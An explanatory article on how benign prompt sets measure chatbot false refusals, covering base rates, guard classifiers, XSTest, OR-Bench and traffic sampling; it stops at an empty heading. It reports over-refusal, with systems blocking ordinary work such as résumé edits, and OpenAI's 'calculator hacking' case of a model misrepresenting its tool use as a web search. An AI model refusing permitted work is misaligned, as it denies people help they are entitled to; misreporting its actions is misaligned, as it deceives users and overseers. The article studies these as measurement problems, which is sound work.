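# Benign prompt sets in chatbot safety testing and how well they represent ordinary traffic

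## Why safety tests need harmless prompts

A benign prompt set is a set of messages that a chatbot should answer. Safety testers run it alongside a set of harmful requests that the chatbot should refuse. Whether a message is benign depends on the safety policy being tested. For example, a question about fatal drug doses may be benign for a hospital's assistant but not for a children's homework helper.

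A safety test made up only of harmful requests is a poor one, because a program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) gives this as the reason the benchmarking firm's new Safety Index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. The index gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests because it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes any safety test as a check of whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. For a benign prompt, the right thing is to answer it properly.

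### What happens to a message

Many chatbots consist of at least two models. The main model writes the replies, and a guard classifier screens prompts or replies and can block them. When a message arrives, the guard classifier scores how harmful it looks, and the system blocks it if the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen. Otherwise the message goes to the main model, which may answer or, because of its training, refuse. A further check may then screen the reply before the user sees it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains that blocking at the input avoids running the main model, while checking the output catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Some products use only one of these checks.

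Screening can happen in stages. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a check on the main model's internal activity, which uses very little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first check escalated about 5.5% of real traffic and that the whole system refused 0.05%, so users saw no refusal in most of the escalated exchanges.

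A chatbot can answer a prompt it should refuse, which engineers call a miss or false negative, or refuse a prompt it should answer, which is a false alarm. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate content, includes examples of both errors. One model flagged a person's harmless remark about themselves, and another passed a slur-free statement that public schools should exclude disabled children. The second model rarely raised false alarms, so a low rate of one error is no evidence about the rate of the other. Two widely used guard classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items, respectively.

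Moving a classifier's threshold usually reduces one kind of error, either missed harmful requests or wrongly flagged benign ones, but increases the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new classifier for its Claude Fable 5 model blocked a particular attack technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. In biology, Anthropic deliberately accepted more wrongly blocked requests. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent them to a less capable model instead. The blocked questions included a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign. A later revision of the classifier cut these diversions by about 85%.

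It makes little difference to users whether the main model refuses a benign prompt or a guardrail blocks it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a guardrail system named Jev, therefore counts both as false refusals, meaning benign prompts that got no proper answer.

### False positive rate and base rate

The false positive rate of a filter is the share of benign prompts that it blocks. The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful, and it does not depend on the filter. An operator cannot work out from either number alone what share of the blocked messages were harmful.

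Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
| Let through | 5 | about 994,900 | about 994,905 |

Of the 5,095 blocked messages, 95 (about 2%) are harmful. The filter blocks about 53 harmless messages for every harmful one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of harmful messages that the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate, the harmful share of what it blocks is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first.

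In a test with 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, the same filter catches 475 of the harmful ones and blocks two or three of the benign ones, so more than 99% of the prompts it blocks are harmful. The filter is no more accurate than before, but false blocks are now a tiny share of the total because the tester raised the base rate of harmful prompts from 0.01% to 50%.

Published test sets vary a good deal in their mix. The test of Jev used 720 harmful and 250 benign prompts. Among the sets that Artificial Analysis ran on guard classifiers, XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts out of 450, and ToxicChat, which consists of real messages to a public chatbot demonstration, is roughly 7% toxic. The imaginary filter would look like this on each mix, if its two error rates stayed the same:

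| Mix of prompts | Harmful share of the prompts | Harmful share of what the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Jev | 74% | 99.8% |
| Half and half | 50% | 99.5% |
| XSTest | 44% | 99.3% |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 93% |
| The service above | 0.01% | 2% |

Summary scores also depend on how much of the test set is harmful. F1, a common one, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). If half the set is harmful, a filter that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. If only 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, the same filter's F1 is 0.0002. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) asks models to judge 1,000 paired ethical and unethical sequences of actions by AI agents. One very small general-purpose model scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, the score it would have got by calling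 every sequence unethical. It still beat the three dedicated guard classifiers in the comparison, whose averages ranged from 0.175 to 0.261.

The remedy is to report the false positive rate on benign prompts separately from the false negative rate on harmful ones, then calculate the consequences for a realistic base rate. The false positive rate can be used to estimate errors across a million messages only if the benign test prompts resemble those messages.

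### Embeddings and clusters

Testers can't read a million messages, so they use a computer to sort them. A model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, so that similar texts get similar lists. Treated as coordinates, these numbers place "Why didn't my bread rise?" near a question about sourdough and far from a request to repair a Python script. An algorithm can then divide the messages into clusters, which are groups of prompts whose embeddings lie close together, without anyone naming the topics beforehand.

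Clusters can show what a small test set contains and what it leaves out. Suppose an algorithm divides the traffic into 100 clusters, with debugging code accounting for 20% of the messages and questions from parents whose child has swallowed a cleaning product accounting for 0.1%. A representative sample of 1,000 prompts, in which each kind appears about as often as in the traffic, would hold about 200 debugging prompts and perhaps one from a worried parent. An evenly spread sample of the same size, which draws a similar number of prompts from each region of the embedding space, might hold ten of each.

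Prompts are close together in this space when they have similar subjects and wording, but they can still deserve different treatment. A question about storing bleach safely may well lie next to a request to hurt someone with it.

### Three uses of a benign set

The most familiar use of benign prompts is to measure false refusals. The tester sends the prompts through the whole system and counts those that get no proper answer. Estimating how often ordinary users are wrongly refused requires a representative sample. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test of an early version of the company's filters on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase the company could not distinguish from chance.

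A tester who wants to know where a filter goes wrong needs difficult cases, such as look-alike prompts, which are benign but resemble harmful ones. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reports that a moderation service scored an F1 of 0.995 on one set of ordinary prompts and 0.896 on a set of harmless prompts that appear harmful. The gap can be much wider in specialised subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper behind Anthropic's early filters, gives a false positive rate of 1.5% on one standard set of chemistry questions and 26% on a harder one. Neither figure predicts what an average user would experience, because few people regularly ask hard chemistry questions, but the second is relevant to chemists.

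Operators also use benign prompts to set a filter's threshold. They score every prompt in the set and place the threshold so that only a tolerable share scores above it. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. A set of 250 prompts is too small to place a threshold that precisely, because 0.1% of it is a quarter of a prompt. A set of 100,000 is large enough, since 100 prompts would score above the threshold. The set should also represent the operator's own traffic. Two of the filters that the researchers had tuned to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, both below the target and one rate nearly twice the other.

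Tuning a threshold on a mixture rich in harmful prompts can make it badly suited to ordinary traffic. To choose its threshold, *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* averages two F1 scores, one for the harmful class and one for the benign, over its 720 harmful and 250 benign prompts. If a stricter threshold raised the number of harmful prompts caught from 648 to 684 and the number of benign prompts blocked from one to six, the average F1 would rise from 0.91 to 0.95, and the stricter threshold would be chosen. On the service with a million messages, the same change would stop five more harmful messages and block about 20,000 more benign ones.

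The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Anthropic's model assess each of its own conversations for misuse. At a false positive rate of 1%, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms. That is far too many for a filter that blocks conversations, but more acceptable for a monitoring system that ranks its alarms for human review, as this one does.

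Finally, developers use everyday prompts to look for misbehaviour by the model itself. An innocent prompt may still produce a faulty reply, such as a deceptive account of the tools the model has used. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to search for such faults. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has a new model write another, and examines the result. In one case, called "calculator hacking", a model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. The method would have exposed this before release, whereas a tester who writes prompts with known dangers in mind would be unlikely to think of it.

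The developer needs prompts in the proportions of real use to estimate how often a fault of this kind will occur after release. An evenly spread sample may be better for finding out whether the fault occurs at all, because it uses fewer prompts on the most common requests. Look-alike prompts would be a poor choice for either purpose, because they concentrate on the border of the safety policy and a model can misreport its tool use far from it, such as in a conversation about train times.

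### Rare events and small sets

In all three uses, a compact set of hundreds to a few thousand prompts is small compared with the traffic it represents, and the events of interest are rare. If 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 2,000 messages will contain no harmful messages about four times out of five. Testers therefore collect harmful prompts separately, so the proportion of harmful prompts in the finished test reflects their choice rather than the traffic.

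False refusals become harder to measure as filters improve. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a filter would block about ten of 2,000 benign prompts. At 0.05% it would block about one, and a slightly different sample could give zero or three. Yet over a million benign messages, the second filter would wrongly block about 4,500 fewer requests than the first.

The model's own misbehaviour can be rarer still. Even with about 1.3 million conversations, OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs at that rate has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 2,000 random prompts with one reply each, so not finding it there puts only a loose upper limit on how common it is. A service that handled 100 million messages a day would produce the fault about 500 times daily.

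## What counts as a benign prompt, and how the choice changes the false-refusal rate

Written policies on which prompts are benign vary widely. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard from AAIG, a research group at Alibaba, that checks for 29 categories of risk. Besides weapons and malware, these include unqualified medical advice that could endanger health, unauthorised legal interpretation and speculative financial advice. Asking whether two painkillers are safe to take together is benign under most chatbots' policies, but possibly not under this guard's.

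Operators often set filters to block more than the policy forbids, which complicates the question of what counts as a benign prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, with stricter filters on Fable. Anthropic defines false positives there as uses that a classifier "is not intended to block", but says the filters will also deliberately block some benign or borderline uses to keep a safety margin.

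The developer therefore doesn't count blocking a harmless question inside the margin as a false positive, although the person who asked it still gets no answer. A tester interested in users' experience should label prompts against the usage policy. An engineer repairing the classifier may prefer to label them against the rule for what it should block, which gives a lower false-refusal rate for the same filter. A published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which standard the tester used.

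### Three grades of benign prompt

A plainly harmless prompt is far from anything the policy restricts, in both subject and wording. Examples include requests for a packing list or a spreadsheet formula, and a system that refuses them is clearly wrong.

A borderline prompt concerns a restricted subject, but a careful reading of the policy still favours answering it. One example is a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Competent reviewers may disagree about such prompts, often because the policy's drafters did not foresee the case.

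A look-alike prompt is one that a tester chose or wrote because it resembles a harmful request. The standard example is "How do I kill a Python process?" A programmer would see that the question is harmless, but a classifier that relies on vocabulary might not. Some look-alikes, such as a novelist's question about poisons, are also borderline, meaning that a person would find it hard to apply the policy to them.

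### Hard cases

A chemistry student asks how nerve agents interfere with an enzyme in the body. The prompt is borderline but benign, because pharmacology textbooks explain the mechanism and a policy against helping people make chemical weapons does not forbid explaining it. A filter with a wide margin may still be designed to block it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology when it relaxed Claude Fable 5's biology filters in August 2026. Under that rule, blocking the student's question may be intended.

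When a security professional asks a chatbot to look for exploitable flaws in a company's source code, nothing in the message proves that the sender works there. Some operators settle the question outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, so the same words can be acceptable from one account and not from another. Labels also go out of date when filters change. Fable 5.1's filters covered the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that they let every user search source code for vulnerabilities. A benign set labelled for the June launch of Fable 5 would have needed relabelling by September.

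The third case is a harmless message inside a worrying conversation, such as a request for a pasta recipe from someone who has been describing suicidal thoughts. Under the policy, the model may need to return gently to the earlier subject, but it has no reason to withhold the recipe. A message can also seem innocent by itself but be harmful in context. "And how long does that usually take?" is a request for help with stalking if it follows five messages about getting into a former partner's phone. The label therefore has to apply to the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including the message the model is asked to answer. Sets of single messages, such as Anthropic's benign-request test in the Fable 5.1 card, leave out these cases.

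Irrelevant context can make a model more likely to refuse a benign prompt. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, gave five commercial models the same 100 benign prompts with and without an unrelated picture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 3 without the picture and 63 with it. GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 4 to 20. The prompts were just as benign with the picture, so the false-refusal rate depends on the whole input, not only on the user's text.

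### How prompts get their labels

The easiest way to identify benign prompts is to use labels that come with the data. Publishers of chat logs often run automatic moderation tools over the messages and include the resulting toxicity flags, as WildChat does, so a tester can keep the messages that were not flagged. But the tools follow their own policies, which typically cover hate, sex, violence and self-harm, so they can pass a politely worded request for malware and flag a love scene in a novel.

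A tester can instead give a language model the right policy and have it judge each prompt, but the verdicts are noisy. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured the noise in a related task, judging whether a chatbot's reply to a harmful request was itself harmful. They sent identical text to the same judge repeatedly, with its randomness setting at zero, and the two verdicts differed in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs of calls. A second judge from another developer agreed with the first on 78% to 87% of replies, depending on the run.

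The first judge also gave no verdict on 240 of 8,003 replies. The second judge labelled 167 of those 240 harmful. If the researchers had counted missing verdicts as "harmless", they would have understated the attacks' success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defences.

Human labels are also imperfect. One of the two researchers labelled 618 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Most were chosen because they were difficult for the judge. Where the judge's five votes had split, the researcher agreed with the majority on 56% of the replies, about what chance would produce. On a random sample of unanimous verdicts, agreement was 79%. When the researcher relabelled 124 replies after an interval, 93% got the same label. Plainly harmless prompts are surely easier to label than these replies, but borderline prompts may not be.

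Errors of this size would greatly distort the measured false-refusal rate of a good filter. Suppose a tester has 2,000 prompts labelled benign, and a filter that blocks 95% of harmful prompts and 0.5% of benign ones. If every label is right, the filter blocks about 10 prompts. If 20 of the prompts are actually harmful, it blocks 19 of those and about 10 of the rest, and the tester reports a rate of 1.45% instead of 0.5%. Mistakes in judging the replies have a similar effect. If a model refuses 10 of the 2,000 prompts and the judge wrongly marks 1% of the other replies as refusals, the tester counts about 30 refusals instead of 10.

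The remedy takes little work, because people need to read only the prompts that the system seems to have blocked or refused, about 30 in either example. The tester should mix these with prompts that the system answered, and should not tell the reviewers which are which. Reviewers who know that a prompt was blocked may excuse the block by deciding that the prompt was not benign.

Blocks by a filter are easier to count than refusals by a model. A filter replaces the reply with a fixed message, which a program can match exactly, and Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted blocks this way. Deciding whether a model has refused takes judgement, because it may decline and then help anyway. When Zhang and colleagues ran one judge for refusals and another for harmful content over 5,000 replies, both judges flagged 259 of them. On benign prompts, testers similarly need a rule for whether a reply that lectures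 the user and answers half the question counts as a proper answer.

### How screening makes a set easier

Testers naturally want to remove every doubtful prompt from a benign set, which lowers the measured false-refusal rate because a filter is most likely to block those prompts. Suppose that 10,000 benign messages from a chatbot's logs include 50 that its filter would wrongly block, a rate of 0.5%. The tester uses a model to discard anything suspicious, and it removes 200 messages, including 40 of the 50. The filter now blocks 10 of the remaining 9,800, or about 0.1%. The measured rate has fallen by four fifths, although the filter would still block the same messages from users.

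The bias is likely to be larger when the screening model and the filter make similar mistakes, and it is total if the tester screens with the filter itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues did this in a study of attacks that make a guard classifier flag innocent pictures. They kept only pictures that the guard had classified as safe, and replaced any accompanying prompt that it wrongly flagged, so the guards' false positive rates before the attack were between 0.0% and 0.4%. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the attack, but those rates are not evidence that guards seldom block harmless material.

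Leaving a set unscreened causes the opposite error, because correct refusals of prompts that violate the policy are counted as false refusals. A reasonable compromise is to remove only the prompts that reviewers agree violate the policy, keep the borderline ones as a separate group, and report the rate with and without that group.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

Two older test sets supply many of the look-alike prompts in current use. Paul Röttger and colleagues published one of them, XSTest, in 2023, when several chatbots had become notorious for refusing innocent questions. It contains 250 safe prompts written by hand, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, violent meaning, like "kill" in the question about the Python process. Others involve figures of speech, definitions, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. XSTest also includes 200 unsafe prompts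 for contrast, many of which differ from a safe one by only a few words. The researchers sorted replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts when run with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

XSTest's labels are unusually dependable because people wrote and checked every prompt. But the set is small, so each refusal of a safe prompt changes the false-refusal rate by 0.4 percentage points, and developers have had years to train their models on similar prompts.

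Justin Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench in 2024, using an automatic process instead of writing prompts by hand. They used one language model to generate harmful requests and rewrite them so that they still sounded harmful but no longer were. They then used several other models to filter out rewrites that remained harmful. This left about 80,000 prompts in ten categories. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused, and a separate set of about 600 harmful prompts helps detect models that answer everything.

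Every benign prompt in OR-Bench is a look-alike, including those outside the hard subset, because each began as a harmful request. Prompts in the hard subset were also selected for refusal, the outcome it measures. A model that behaves like those used for the selection will refuse a large share of the subset, even if it rarely refuses benign requests from ordinary users. Zhang, Guan and colleagues therefore describe the hard prompts as "a worst case and never a deployment rate". The subset can still be used to compare systems or to find out what triggers their refusals.

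### The same guards on easy and hard prompts

Newer studies reuse these sets, often several at a time, so readers can see how much the false-refusal rate depends on the prompts. Zhang, Guan and colleagues ran three guard classifiers on 100 prompts from the hard subset and 100 from ORBench-1k, which they treat as ordinary benign traffic. They counted only blocks by the guards, not refusals by the model behind them.

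| Guard classifier | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Hard benign prompts blocked (of 100) | "Ordinary" benign prompts blocked (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 76 | 14 |

The choice of benign prompts changes which guard looks best. A simple score is the number of harmful requests blocked minus the number of benign prompts blocked. With the easier benign prompts, WildGuard scores 87, GuardReasoner-VL 85 and Llama Guard 3 80. With the hard ones, Llama Guard 3 scores 71 and the other two score 22 and 23. Samples of 100 are too small to draw much from the ranking on the easier prompts, but chance could not plausibly explain Llama Guard 3's lead on the hard ones.

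Even the rates in the right-hand column probably overstate false refusals in daily use, because the prompts come from a benchmark of benign prompts that resemble harmful ones rather than from user logs. A shop assistant chatbot that blocked 13% of benign prompts would be unusable. The 13% figure is also imprecise, since 13 blocks in 100 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 21%.

### Separating the model's refusals from the filter's

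Alotaibi and Ahmed counted both filter blocks and model refusals. They put up to seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and tested the system on two sets of benign prompts. One set was 100 prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark, each a harmless counterpart to a harmful request on the same subject. The other was a sample of 400 prompts from OR-Bench.

| System | False refusals, 100 matched prompts | False refusals, 400 OR-Bench prompts |
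|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8% | 16% |
| Model with a guard classifier | 26% | 35% |
| Model with a classifier reading its middle layer | 26% | 25% |
| Model with a system prompt that encourages refusal | 39% | 86% |
| Model with all seven safeguards | 83% | 99.5% |

Total refusal rates are misleading for both classifiers because they include the model's own refusals. With the guard classifier, the total is nine points higher on OR-Bench than on the matched prompts, but eight of those points come from the model, which refuses more on OR-Bench even without the guard. The guard itself blocked about 18 answers per hundred prompts on the matched set and 19 on OR-Bench. The classifier that reads the model's middle layer has almost equal totals on the two sets, yet it blocked 18 answers per hundred on the matched prompts and only 9 on OR-Bench.

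The researchers had set the thresholds of several safeguards, including the middle-layer classifier, to block 1% of a separate collection of 805 general instructions. The block rate did not stay at 1% on the new prompts. A similar classifier on an early layer was better at telling two collections of harmless text apart than at telling harmful text from harmless. It seems to have been reacting partly to the style of a collection, which is a serious problem for anyone who tunes a filter on one benign set and applies it to different users.

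Testing safeguards one at a time also understated the false-refusal rate. Tested individually, the seven safeguards refused 60% of the matched prompts between them. The full system refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards alter the model's input, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On OR-Bench, the full system answered 2 of the 400 prompts. With Llama 2, a more cautious model, it answered no benign prompts.

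The single safeguard in the table that causes the most false refusals is an instruction in the system prompt. It doesn't block any prompts itself, but it makes the model refuse some that it would otherwise have answered. Zhang, Guan and colleagues saw the same effect with a longer instruction that tells the model to check each request for danger before answering. On the matched prompts from JailbreakBench, it raised GPT-4o mini's refusals from 4% to 59% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 3% to 14%. A change to a chatbot's system prompt is therefore enough reason to run the benign set again.

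### Look-alikes against real conversations

*PGuard* includes a comparison with real conversations. The guard is a small add-on that reads the main model's internal activity, and its developers tested several versions alongside other guards on four sets. XSTest and OR-Bench served as look-alikes. For benign traffic they used WildChat and Alpaca, a collection of instructions that a language model generated in 2023. These are the shares of prompts that five of the guards blocked:

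| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard (one version, on the model Qwen3-8B) | 10.06% | 2.18% | 0.24% | 7.43% |
| WildGuard | 1.07% | 8.64% | 0.62% | 5.47% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 10.32% |
| GradSafe | 14.89% | 5.93% | 0.14% | 1.45% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.88% | 7.71% | 0.43% | 13.02% |

Three of the five guards blocked more messages from WildChat than from OR-Bench, which suggests that look-alikes are not simply a harder version of ordinary traffic. A good result on look-alikes also doesn't predict a good one on conversations. YuFeng-XGuard has the lowest rate in the table on OR-Bench but the second highest on WildChat, while GradSafe has the highest on XSTest and the lowest on WildChat.

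A likely reason is that some WildChat messages are not benign. People also use chatbots for sexual and abusive material, and a guard is right to block whatever its policy forbids. Suppose 8% of the WildChat messages in the test broke the policy, and PGuard caught 90% of them while wrongly blocking 0.24% of the rest. It would then block about 7.4% of all the messages, which is what the developers observed, and its false positive rate would be no higher than on Alpaca. If every message was benign, the false positive rate was 7.43%, about thirty times as high. Somebody would have to read a sample of the blocked messages to find out which is closer to the truth.

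The false-refusal rate also depends on how borderline prompts are counted. Qwen3Guard has a separate label for controversial messages, which the researchers counted as unsafe in this test. This probably explains part of Qwen3Guard's high rate on WildChat. The same classifier would block fewer messages for an operator who let controversial ones through.

*PGuard* also gives an average over Alpaca and WildChat, which is 3.83% for the version in the first row. That figure describes neither machine-written instructions nor real conversations. The same version flagged a larger share of prompts on XSTest than on OR-Bench, but a smaller share of replies (2.43% compared with 6.52%).

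WildGuard appears in both this study and the one by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, so its results can be compared across several grades of prompt. It blocked 78% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and 13% of the supposedly ordinary ones. In Alibaba's test it blocked 8.64% on OR-Bench, 5.47% on WildChat, 1.07% on XSTest and 0.62% on Alpaca. The two teams may have used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain a more than hundredfold range.

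A whole service's false positive rate can be estimated as the average of the rates for each grade, weighted by that grade's share of the benign traffic. Suppose that 98% of the benign messages resemble Alpaca, 1.9% resemble the "ordinary" OR-Bench prompts and 0.1% resemble the hard ones. With WildGuard's rates of 0.62%, 13% and 78%, the total is about 0.93%. The look-alikes in the two OR-Bench groups make up only 2% of these messages but account for about a third of the false blocks. If the "ordinary" OR-Bench share were 5%, the total would be about 1.3%. These shares are invented, and a look-alike benchmark can't be used to estimate the real ones.

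### Developers' tests and deployed filters

Anthropic's early Constitutional Classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of hard chemistry questions, nearly 70 times the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals they caused in production traffic.

When a refusal rate is as low as the later system's 0.05%, it no longer approximates the false-refusal rate well, because some of the refusals are correct. If 1 message in 10,000 were harmful and the system refused 95% of those, about a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

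Developers usually report benign-request tests of the main model separately, in its system card. Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. For Claude Opus 5, it reported an over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. According to the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 2026, the newer model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. It also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, so it may be willing to help partly because it is less cautious.

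Anthropic ran those tests on Mythos 5.1, the configuration with looser filters, so they measure how often the model itself refuses sensitive but benign requests. They give little indication of how often Fable 5.1's stricter filters block users in biology or cybersecurity. A developer that tests this way can truthfully report almost no over-refusal even if its customers complain of constant blocks.

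This is roughly what happened when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that prompts flagged by the filters never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. The API, the interface that programmers use, returned a refusal unless the programmer had arranged for Opus 4.8 to take over.

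The same filter mistake could therefore give a programmer a false refusal on a benign prompt, but give an app user an answer from a less capable model. That answer might or might not have been a proper one. Testers could easily miss the substitution. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered.

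*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, quotes the launch announcement as stating that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. The newsletter nevertheless judged from examples circulating online that the filters "appear quite sensitive". The two observations are compatible. If sessions averaged 20 messages, and each message had the same independent chance of triggering a filter, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would mean that about 1 message in 390 triggered one. Some of those fallbacks would have been justified, so the false positive rate would be lower still.

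An average over all sessions can hide a small group of users who are blocked nearly every time. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news article from the period, quotes a customer who reported that Fable 5's filter fired on the first turn of practically every session in Claude Code. The customer said that in one session the only user input was "hello!" and there were no files or tool results yet. A programming tool normally sends its own instructions with the user's message, so the filter may have been scoring much more than the greeting. A benign set made only of user messages would not reproduce such a fault.

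Other customers filed bug reports about a refusal to help edit the résumé of an "Application Security Architect" and about blocks affecting software for managing non-research laboratories. Both seem to be natural look-alikes, ordinary office work that shares vocabulary with hacking or biology. These reports prove that a fault exists but cannot show how common it is, because people whose sessions go smoothly have no reason to file one.

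Anthropic's later changes reduced the number of blocks without removing the safety margin. The August revision deliberately kept some biology subjects blocked, and blocking questions about them would not count as an error by the company's definition. In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Fable 5.2, released in November, again shares its underlying model with a Mythos version, and its cybersecurity and biology filters allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone.

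## What counts as ordinary traffic

Ordinary traffic means the messages a deployed chatbot receives, in the proportions in which it receives them. Both vary with the product, the period, the users and their languages, so a tester who wants a false-refusal rate for everyday use has to specify a population before sampling from it. "ChatGPT traffic" is too vague, but the tester could use "messages in English to ChatGPT's personal plans in September 2026", which also makes clear that the unit is messages rather than conversations or people.

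*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) used a language model to sort about 1.1 million messages from ChatGPT's personal plans by topic. Technical help, which covers programming, mathematics and data analysis, fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. The researchers suggest that programming may have moved to the API and coding agents. If so, a benign set drawn from the chat app misses much of what programmers now ask. Over the same year, writing fell from 36% to 24% and requests for information rose from 14% to 24%, so even a perfectly representative sample from mid-2024 would have had the wrong proportions by mid-2025.

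Researchers disagree about what causes such shifts. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year, mainly because existing users changed their habits. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that individuals changed very little, and that the overall mix changed because newcomers behaved differently. Where newcomers cause the change, a tester can't keep a prompt set up to date by going back to the same volunteers.

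### Messages, conversations and users

Suppose that a chatbot has 100,000 users in a month, and that a few of them write most of the messages:

| Group | Users | Conversations | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users (1 conversation of 2 messages each) | 90,000 | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| Students (10 conversations of 4 messages each) | 8,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| Programmers (25 conversations of 30 messages each) | 2,000 | 50,000 | 1,500,000 |

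A tester who wants 1,000 prompts can draw them in several ways, all of them random:

| What the tester draws | From casual users | From students | From programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, then one message from each | 900 | 80 | 20 |
| Conversations, then one message from each | 409 | 364 | 227 |
| Messages | 90 | 160 | 750 |
| Messages, after keeping at most six per user | 750 | 200 | 50 |

If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the programmers' messages and 0.1% of everyone else's, the expected false-refusal rate is 0.12% if the tester samples users, 0.30% if the tester samples conversations, and 0.78% if the tester samples messages. An operator who wants to know how many messages the filter wrongly blocks needs the last figure. The first weights every person equally, so it is closer to a typical user's experience. If the blocks are independent of each other, about 2.5% of users, including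 practically every programmer, will meet at least one false refusal over the month.

Whether traffic is counted by conversation or by message matters in real data too. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, sorted 37,845 Australian conversations from a later version of WildChat by task. Translation accounted for 9.06% of conversations and tutoring for 5.85%, a ratio of about three to two. But tutoring conversations averaged 3.13 turns and translation conversations only 1.35, so there were about three tutoring messages for every two about translation.

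In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI replayed old conversations with a new model. They drew user messages at random from ChatGPT's logs, each with the conversation that preceded it, so a conversation with 30 user messages was 30 times as likely to supply a given test prompt as a conversation with one. When they used WildChat instead, they drew whole conversations and replaced only the final reply, so each conversation counted once, whatever its length, and the model did not answer the earlier messages again.

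Chatterji and colleagues sampled conversations, then took one message from each. They weighted the results to match the number of messages sent each day, which corrects for differences in daily volume but not in conversation length. For a separate group of about 130,000 users, they drew one sample in proportion to message volume and another with up to six messages per person. The cap keeps the heaviest users from dominating the second sample, but that sample no longer matches the traffic.

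### Developers' own logs

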